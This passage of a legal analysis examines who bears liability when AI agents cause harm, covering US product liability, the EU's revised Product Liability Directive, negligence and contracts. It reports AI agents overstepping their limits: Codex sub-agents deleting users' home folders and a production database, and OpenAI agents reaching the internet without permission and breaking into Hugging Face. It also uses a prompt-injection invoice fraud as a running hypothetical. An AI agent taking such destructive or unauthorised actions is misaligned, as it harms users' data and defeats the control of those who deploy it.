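The Third Restatement covers people "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", which leaves out a volunteer who publishes a plugin as a hobby. A company can be covered even if it charges nothing, because Section 20 includes businesses that give products away to promote other sales. A model provider that offers a free harness to attract paying customers would probably count. Character.AI was also free to use, with a premium version at $9.99 a month.

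If a defective agent overheated a machine and burned down a business's workshop, the business could sue for the damage to the building. But when agents fail, businesses mostly lose money, data and working time, as PocketOS did. Product liability covers harm to people and to property other than the product itself, and the economic loss rule limits tort claims for purely financial loss, so a business usually has to rely on its contracts.

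### What could the accounting firm's client claim?

The client can probably sue even without having used the agent. Many states protect bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures, and Florida has done so since 1976.

The harness maker is the best defendant if it is a business. It supplied the plugin that mislabelled the invoice, and it let the agent pay a new account without approval. The client could argue that either was a design defect with an obvious alternative. The harness maker's best defence to the labelling claim would be that the new maintainer introduced the error after the firm installed the harness, but that would not excuse the missing approval step.

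The client would have a harder case against the model provider, which rented out a general-purpose model and, as far as anyone knows, had no part in designing this harness. The client would have to prove that the model itself was defective, probably by showing that comparable models refused the same invoice much more often. The plugin had the clearest defect, but its maintainer would escape strict liability if the plugin was an unpaid hobby. The accounting firm sells accounting services, so a claim against it would normally depend on carelessness or its contract with the client.

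Even with a strong claim against the harness maker, the client probably could not recover the $100,000, because it is a purely financial loss. The client would have a better chance of recovering for the deleted files, but would have to persuade a court that they count as property and then put a value on them. If the same agent had managed the client's heating and started a fire, the client could have claimed for the damage to the house.

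## How does the new European product liability law treat each supplier?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, lists software among the products it covers, so the accounting firm's client would not have to argue about whether software is a product. The directive holds manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products. It covers harm only to natural persons, so the firm itself could not claim if it is a company.

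### Which countries are ready?

The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products from December 9 itself uncovered, because the 1985 law that the Directive replaces covers only products from before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) corrected the date.

Each member state has to pass its own laws to put a directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Twelve other countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress.

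Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), so at least four countries had finished by early December. Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to pass theirs in the autumn. Austria will almost certainly be late. Its parliament still had no government bill on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. An Austrian whose files an agent deletes in January may have to rely on the old law or seek damages from the state for its delay, unless a court can interpret the old law to match the Directive.

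Products that reached the market before December 9 stay under the 1985 rules in every EU country. This could keep many agents outside the new law at first, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification arrives as an update. A routine bug fix would not be a substantial modification, but an update that let a chat program make bank payments probably would be if the maker's original risk assessment had not foreseen it.

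### Products, services and information

The recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) state that software is a product whether customers run it on their own computers or use it over the internet. This removes the American argument that a hosted model is only a service. The recitals mention AI systems rather than models, but a hosted model is software that customers use over a network, so it very probably qualifies as a product.

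The Directive also covers a "related service", a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If the product's manufacturer controls the connection, the service counts as a component of the product. A hosted model can therefore be both a product itself and a component of a harness that depends on it.

Information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. Most skills on ClawHub are plain text, so there is some doubt about whether they are products. A skill's author could claim to have published a document. But an agent carries out a skill's instructions much as a computer carries out a program, and the recitals treat software as a product partly because running it can cause damage. The victim seems to have the better argument, though no court has decided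 the question yet.

### Which losses count?

Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

The last item depends on how people use the data, whether or not it is "personal data" that identifies someone. A private collection of recipes qualifies, but a company's customer list does not. The Directive also treats mixed use differently for property and for data. A laptop that someone uses both at home and for work counts as property, but a file with both uses is outside the data rule. The recitals justify excluding such files by citing the risk of too many lawsuits.

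The victim can claim the cost of restoring the data and any financial loss caused by its destruction. If a free backup exists, the victim usually has nothing to claim. A leak falls under data-protection law instead, because the owner still has the data.

Purely financial loss does not by itself create a claim, which is a serious limitation for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It also notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

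### The Codex file deletions

Several reports from July 2026 show how the data rule might work. They concern Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 10 the AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex* records that he was using Codex in a high-autonomy mode for a cleanup task. A sub-agent that was supposed to review the work got a folder's location wrong and deleted files from his home folder until Shumer stopped it. Days later the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that the same model had deleted his entire production database, according to a comment on Slashdot (2026).

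Thibault Sottiaux gave OpenAI's account in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine the home folder's location to use a temporary one, then deleted the real folder by what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake". OpenAI had patched the flaw by August 20, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

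The new law can't apply to the deletions in July. If the same thing happened to a European user in 2027, with a version of Codex first released that year, the user would not need to work out whether the harness or the model had failed, because OpenAI makes both.

The user could claim for family photographs but not for a start-up's contracts. A photograph that the user had also put on the company's website would probably be excluded. Lemos's database would not qualify if it served a business, and neither would PocketOS's. Someone would have to sort each file in a founder's home folder as private or business, and the agent might have deleted the list of files too. If a specialist charged €2,000 to recover the whole disk, a court would also have to decide how much of the bill was for private files.

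Calling the deletion an honest mistake would not help OpenAI, because liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault or intent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand, but this would help only a little, because according to the recitals a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

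OpenAI's best argument would be that the user chose full access without a sandbox. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault, and someone who switched off the protections and kept no backup might well lose part of the claim. But OpenAI could foresee that people would use a mode it offered, and giving an agent permission to reach every file is different from accepting that a cleanup task may delete them all. A court would probably find the product defective, although under the law the later patch would not be enough on its own to prove it.

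### Defects that appear after release

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, which other products it will connect to, and whether it can learn after release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. An agent's maker will therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour.

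Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, a related service or a missing security update within their control. A manufacturer that can still send updates, directly or through another company, still controls the product. The Directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that doesn't fix a dangerous flaw may have to pay for the damage. If it issued the update and the owner didn't install it, the owner's claim is much weaker.

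The harness maker's liability for a defective plugin depends on whether it consented to the plugin's integration or supply. Shipping the plugin with the harness counts as consent, but allowing plugins in general or recommending certain brands does not. The recitals give the example of a television maker that presents a video app as part of the television, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television maker and the app's maker are both liable for a defect in the app, even if the defect appears after the sale.

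By the same reasoning, if a company advertises that its harness can read invoices, it would be liable for the invoice plugin the harness relies on. If the company let a new maintainer supply updates, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the plugin was harmless when the customer installed the harness. That argument is more likely to succeed in the United States. A plugin that the user finds on ClawHub is different, because the harness maker may only have made it possible to install.

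Suppliers can also use the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It won't help much when an agent follows instructions hidden in a document, because experts have known about this kind of attack, called prompt injection, for years, even though they can't fully prevent it. A model provider would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance. Countries can depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

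### Who is liable?

The Directive gives the victim several possible defendants.

| Party | When it is liable | Likely example in an agent stack |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, including through a component it integrated or allowed | A company that sells a harness or complete agent under its own name |
| Component manufacturer | Its defective component made the finished product defective | A model provider or a commercial plugin author |
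| Substantial modifier | It changed the product significantly without the maker's consent, then supplied it or put it into service | A company that turns a coding agent into one that pays bills |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European company that brings an American harness to the EU market |
| Distributor | The victim can't identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | A software reseller |
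| Online platform | As for a distributor, if it also led consumers to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplied the product | A plugin marketplace that presents plugins as its own |

A component manufacturer can be liable even if it did not help design the finished product. It has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's maker. In the invoice case, the model provider could argue that its model followed the fraudster's instructions only because the harness labelled them as trusted. The defence would fail if the model often followed such instructions even when they were correctly labelled.

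The platform rule applies only to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders. A registry of free plugins from anonymous authors will rarely qualify. The importer rule also has a gap, because there may be no importer to sue if a European downloads a harness directly from an American company. The American company is still liable, but the victim may have to pursue it abroad.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", and a business can put a product into service without selling it. A firm that writes its own harness and connects it to a rented model probably fits the definition, while one that buys a finished agent and changes a few ordinary settings probably doesn't. Many deployers fall between these cases and may not realise that by assembling an agent they have taken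 on a manufacturer's liability.

### Free software inside a commercial product

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't by itself make it commercial, and software from a non-profit organisation is normally exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

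Software can be commercial even if it is free of charge. As in American law, a harness that a model provider gives away to attract paying customers would probably count as commercial, even if all its code is public.

If a company builds a volunteer's plugin into a product it sells, the company is liable for the plugin's defects and the volunteer is not. Under the Directive, the company can recover what it pays in compensation only from others who are liable, which excludes the volunteer. This is sensible because the company chose the plugin and earns money from the product.

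The law works less well when users get software directly from volunteers, with no company involved in supplying it. Someone who downloads a volunteer-built harness at home and loses family photographs because of its bundled plugin has no claim against the people who wrote the harness or the plugin. The only possible defendant might be the company that hosts the model, and the model may not have been defective.

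### Getting the evidence

A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. When an agent fails, most of the evidence is on someone else's servers. Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

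The defendant can ask for the victim's evidence too, but the Directive's disclosure rules, in Article 9, don't apply to third parties. If the client sues only the harness maker, the client has to ask the accounting firm for its logs or use whatever national procedure allows. This is a serious gap because those logs may be the best record of what the plugin did.

The court presumes that a product was defective in any of these situations:

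- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. From December 2027, a harness with insecure defaults could fail the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and so trigger this presumption.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that erases a home folder while tidying up seems fairly close to that.

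Once the victim has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

Another presumption, probably the most important for AI, applies when the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The victim then needs to show only that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible reason for such difficulty and say that the victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Reruns in which a corrected label prevented nearly all the fraudulent payments would be strong evidence of the causal link.

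The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they still put victims in a much better position than the Texas rule on malfunctions does. The rules may also differ between EU countries. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and this may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

### Paying the victim, then suing the supplier

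If several suppliers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. That supplier can then seek contributions from the others under national law, but it can't make the victim wait while the suppliers settle their shares.

The defendant's liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. The recitals specifically mention an attacker who exploits a vulnerability. A harness maker therefore can't reduce what it owes the client by blaming the fraudster. It also can't do so by blaming the accounting firm's carelessness, unless the client is legally responsible for the firm's conduct.

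Article 15 bans contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the victim. A user who clicked "I accept" on a page disclaiming all responsibility can still claim in full. Companies can divide the risk among themselves by contract, so a model provider might require a harness maker to reimburse it for any claim.

The Directive lets a product's maker agree not to seek reimbursement from the supplier of a software component, if that supplier has fewer than 50 employees and meets certain financial limits. A three-person company that sells an invoice plugin would benefit from such a promise, if it had the bargaining power to get one. The victim can still sue the plugin company directly.

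Victims generally have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and a liable party. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market.

### Is the law too strict or too narrow?

German industry considers the new rules too strict. The industry federation BDI complained in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) that the changes tilt a balanced system against companies and could encourage abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. In *Product liability extended*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) predict more litigation and point out that the law has no ceiling on liability. In a statement to parliament, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), they objected to the disclosure rules as procedurally unfair.

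The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because a rival could learn a lot from a model provider's training records. But a court must limit disclosure to what the case needs, and it can restrict who sees the documents. Without some access, hardly anyone outside the provider could prove that a model was defective. The fear of abusive lawsuits is less convincing for agents, at least for now, because the Directive excludes the losses agents most often cause, which are losses of professional data and money.

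Component makers have a stronger complaint. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, drew attention to the burden on them in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A small plugin company can be liable for the victim's whole loss even if the harness maker could have prevented it with an approval step. The plugin company has to pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the harness maker.

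The Directive looks too narrow from the victim's side. It keeps the basic burden of proof on the injured person and retains the development-risk defence. Its rule on mixed-use data is especially hard on freelancers, who often keep private and professional data in the same files. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it in October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). A year later, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules, with one Green member of the European Parliament saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

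The comparison is fair for a deleted photo album, but the new Directive already treats software much like the charger. Its larger gap is that it doesn't cover money an agent loses.

### The client's files and the client's money

Suppose the accounting firm and its client are in Germany, and every part of the agent reached the market after December 8, 2026.

The client could plausibly claim for the loss of their personal files. Suppose a specialist charges €3,000 to recover some of them, and the client owes €8,000 in extra tax because the receipts for certain deductions are gone. The client could claim the full €11,000, because both amounts result from the destruction of data. If the firm had restored everything from a backup at no cost to the client, the client would probably have nothing to claim.

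The harness maker could object that an accounting firm uses its clients' files for professional purposes, even if the clients don't. The Directive doesn't specify whose purposes count. Because it aims to protect private individuals, a court should probably look at the client's use. But the recitals exclude data with any professional use, so the receipts the firm worked on are more likely to be excluded than family letters it only stored.

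If the harness maker is a business, it is the obvious defendant, because it shipped the plugin that mislabelled the invoice and let the agent delete files without asking anyone. The plugin's maintainer owes nothing if they maintained it as a hobby. The firm rented the model separately, so the harness maker may not be liable for the model as a component. The client could still sue the model provider, but would have to show that the model itself was defective.

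If volunteers made the harness and never sold it, the accounting firm might be the manufacturer, because it combined the harness with a rented model, gave the agent access to its bank and its clients' files, and used it in its business. A court could decide that the firm had produced an agent for its own use. It could also decide that installing a program and entering a model's access key isn't manufacturing, which would leave only the model provider.

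None of these suppliers owes the client the $100,000 under the Directive, because the payment damaged no property and did not result from the deletion of the files. The client would have to recover it through contract, negligence or another part of national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

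## What do negligence, agency and contract law add?

The accounting firm's client is unlikely to recover the $100,000 under American or European product liability law. Liability under negligence law depends on who was careless, under agency law on who is responsible for delegated work, and under contract law on who promised what to whom. Contract law matters most here because the client lost only money.

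### Carelessness at each layer

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

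B < P × L

Suppose the accounting firm's agent pays 50 new accounts a year, and an employee who earns $60 an hour needs five minutes to phone each supplier first. The calls cost $250 a year. If the yearly chance of a $100,000 fraud is 1%, the expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the calls is careless. The calls are worth making if the chance is above 0.25%. This comparison explains why a missing approval step is hard to defend, although juries rarely do the calculation and nobody knows the true probability.

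| Party | What might count as careless | The client's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Renting out a model that often obeys hidden instructions, without proper tests or warnings | Showing that better training was available and would have stopped this payment |
| Harness maker | Shipping a plugin it never tested, and letting payments through without approval | Showing that it owed a duty to a stranger who lost only money |
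| Plugin's maintainer | Passing a stranger's text to the model as trusted | The same duty problem, and a hobbyist may have no money to pay |
| Accounting firm | Giving the agent full access to the bank account | Finding the settings and logs, if the agent or the firm has deleted them |

Any of them may still be liable despite the fraudster's crime. A crime by someone else usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, and fraud is probably foreseeable when an approval step exists largely to stop it.

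#### Warnings and published practice

What a defendant knew affects what a court expects of it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers ought to know that this kind of harm can happen. Under the common-law cases they cite, a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse the deployer. They also propose a registry for AI agents, which gives them an interest in presenting the legal risk as large, but this part of their argument is fairly orthodox.

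It applies more strongly to a model provider than to a ten-person accounting firm that has never heard of prompt injection. The firm's best defense is that it relied on its suppliers. But accountants know about invoice fraud, which long predates AI. A careful accountant checks a supplier's new bank details whether a person or a program makes the payment.

Each new disclosure makes it harder for model providers to plead ignorance. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's position that the recent break-ins by several companies' models look less like AI magic than like foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI companies should not get exemptions from liability.

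Published security guidance also helps to define reasonable care, although courts don't treat it as conclusive. A harness maker that ignored the Model Context Protocol's advice to show users the exact command before installing a plugin would have to explain why. A company can also be negligent while following common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats were liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them. By the same reasoning, the 13 suppliers that gave OX Security much the same answer about stdio can't prove they took reasonable care by showing that the others agreed.

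Deployers need to review their logs as well as keep them. Lowenstein Sandler advises them to ask who reviews the logs, how often, and what triggers a review. Logs can also be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. OpenAI's records show that staff saw agents accessing the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A plaintiff would call this a warning that OpenAI ignored.

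Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, repairs a company makes after an incident generally can't be used in court to prove it was negligent. Railway could therefore add its 48-hour delay without giving PocketOS evidence of negligence. The rule is sensible because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to leave a flaw in place until the lawsuit ended.

### Why victims usually sue the deployer first

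The deployer is the party the victim knows. It accepted the victim's money or data and chose to put an agent in charge of them.

Agency law also suggests that the deployer is responsible. It governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees, and it normally makes an employer liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, because a program isn't a legal person, so an AI "agent" is not an agent in the legal sense.

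*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

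The case is weak as a precedent. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. No supplier of the chatbot took part, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether Air Canada or a vendor should pay. Moffatt won by showing that the airline had carelessly given false information to a customer, who relied on it. The accounting firm's client, by contrast, didn't rely on any statement from the agent, which sent the money away.

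Treating software as an instrument also leaves a gap. If a human bookkeeper had carelessly paid the fraudster, the firm would be liable however well it had trained and supervised the bookkeeper. If software made the same mistake, and the firm had chosen it carefully and limited it sensibly, the client might have no negligence claim, because the firm took reasonable care and software can't be negligent. In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed closing the gap by judging what AI programs do against objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. That would be fairer to victims, who can't choose whether a person or a program handles their money.

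Agency law can sometimes reach upstream suppliers as well. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against a company selling AI software for screening job applicants, alleging that employers had handed it part of the hiring decision and that it had acted as their agent. But the case concerned anti-discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, and no equivalent statute covers paying invoices.

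### The economic loss rule

Even a clearly careless supplier may owe nothing for lost money unless the loss came with an injury or property damage, because the economic loss rule also applies to negligence claims.

The rule stops a company from using negligence law to escape the terms of a contract it made with another company. It also prevents liability with no clear limit between strangers, since one software failure can cost money to millions of people the supplier has never dealt with. Exceptions vary by state, but common ones cover professionals such as accountants, careless false statements like Air Canada's, and duties that exist independently of a contract.

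#### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, claiming losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited any liability to "single-digit millions".

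In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the case proceed. Delta could pursue its claims of gross negligence (a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence) and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim. The economic loss rule didn't defeat the claims at that stage because Delta alleged breaches of duties independent of the contract. For example, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had switched off automatic updates, and that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

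Like the ruling in *Garcia*, this one tested only the allegations, so it doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that its liability cap fails. But it suggests that a harness maker may face more than a contract claim if it pushes a new plugin version onto machines whose owners have refused updates.

#### MOVEit

The MOVEit litigation is closer to the accounting firm's case because most of the victims had no contract with the software's maker. In May 2023 a criminal group exploited an unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-sending program from Progress Software, and stole data on over 90 million people from more than 2,700 organisations. Many of these people were several steps away from Progress. California's public pension fund used a company called PBI to check whether its members had died, and PBI used MOVEit. A retired member had probably never heard of PBI or Progress.

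The federal courts sent the lawsuits to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts. In December 2024 she largely rejected the defendants' argument that the victims lacked an injury that would let them sue. In July 2025 she dismissed some of the claims in a group of test cases and let others proceed. So being several tiers removed from the victims did not end the case for the defendants, but no trial has determined how much each tier owes.

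Courts disagree about how the economic loss rule applies to stolen data. In 2009 the highest court in Massachusetts used it to block negligence claims by credit unions that had to replace their members' cards after a breach at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue over a breach. It held that an employer that collects its staff's data has a duty to protect it, whatever the contract provides. Those employees had a direct relationship with UPMC, but a retired teacher has no such relationship with Progress.

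Some organisations closer to the victims than the software supplier have chosen to pay. The National Student Clearinghouse, which used MOVEit to handle student records for thousands of schools, agreed to settle for $9.95 million, though settling isn't an admission of fault. Similarly, an early plaintiff in the Mercor breach sued the company that held the data but not the supplier of the poisoned software.

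### How contracts move the loss

Suppliers use standard contract clauses to decide in advance who bears a loss. A disclaimer withdraws promises about quality that the law would otherwise imply. A liability cap limits how much a supplier pays for a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement both disclaimed most warranties, excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over twelve months. Both promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, except for some claims that arose when a customer combined it with other companies' products. Neither made a similar promise for cases where an agent pays the wrong person.

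Customers also had to indemnify the providers for some claims arising from the customers' own use. OpenAI's 2023 business terms expressly included applications that the customer had built, so this duty could apply to a harness maker that uses OpenAI's models.

If the accounting firm pays its model provider $200 a month, a twelve-month cap would limit its claim to $2,400, and it would first have to show that the provider broke the contract. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Warranty Disclaimer*, an analysis on a site that tracks companies' terms, concludes that the risk of relying on Claude's output lies entirely with the user. That is nearly true for a small customer, but it overstates the law, because many courts won't enforce a cap against deliberate harm and some won't enforce one against gross negligence. This is one reason Delta alleged gross negligence rather than ordinary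 carelessness.

Open-source licences give users even less. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies software "as is" and disclaims all liability. The Apache licence has similar terms but lets anyone who redistributes the software offer a warranty, usually for a fee. A business that wants a warranty for an open-source harness can therefore pay a company for one, but it shouldn't expect one from the volunteers.

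None of these clauses binds an outside victim who never agreed to them. The accounting firm's client didn't accept the model provider's terms or the plugin's licence, so neither can limit the client's claim. But the economic loss rule may still block it.

Contracts can also require suppliers to share information. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require those suppliers to report incidents that start on their side. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests for information. A deployer would want its suppliers to owe it the same cooperation, particularly in preserving logs, but a small firm has little power to negotiate for it.

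### What insurers cover

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes. But Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs badly, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters.

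General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so it probably wouldn't have paid the $100,000 even without an AI exclusion. The accounting firm should look at its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its work for clients, and its crime policy. Crime policies often define payment fraud as deceiving an employee. Here the fraudster deceived a program, so an insurer could refuse to pay. The firm should agree on the wording with its insurer before it lets an agent make payments.

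### Two cases against OpenAI

The 2026 suits over OpenAI's agents won't settle most of these questions, because neither is an ordinary claim by a victim for damages. They are two separate cases, though some coverage could suggest there is only one, since both concern the Hugging Face intrusion, name the same two defendants and are in San Francisco Superior Court.

| | The nonprofit's suit | *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* |
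|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta |
| Filed | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, based on a breach of the state's computer crime law | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| What the plaintiff wants | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents; no damages | Orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

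#### The nonprofit's suit

California's computer crime law mainly lets the owner of the affected computers sue for damages, and Hugging Face hasn't joined the case. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to sue over business practices that break other laws. Such plaintiffs can seek court orders and restitution but not damages.

LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, so LASST's isn't far-fetched. But the association's members had dealt with the insurer it was suing, and LASST's connection to Hugging Face is more remote.

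The harder question is what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But barring that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the access. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June partly support this, but OpenAI could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

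#### The state's suit

The attorney general doesn't have to show that the state lost money, and can ask for penalties. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

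The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could ask for far more by counting each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

The public nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing interfered with rights that the whole community shares. The theory is uncertain. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected the theory for an opioid maker.

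The state's case overlaps with negligence on whether the harm was foreseeable. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment flawed (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court agreed, later victims could more easily argue that OpenAI should have taken more care.

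*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its objection to being singled out is a weak defence, for the same reason that the tugboat owners lost, but the reports and safeguards are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes.

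As last reported, neither case had moved past allegations and denials. Even if the state wins everything it seeks, Hugging Face may not recover its clean-up costs, because restitution normally returns money the defendant received, and OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's suit of June 2026 does include a negligence claim, but that claim concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than break-ins by agents.

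#### Anthropic's warning to investors

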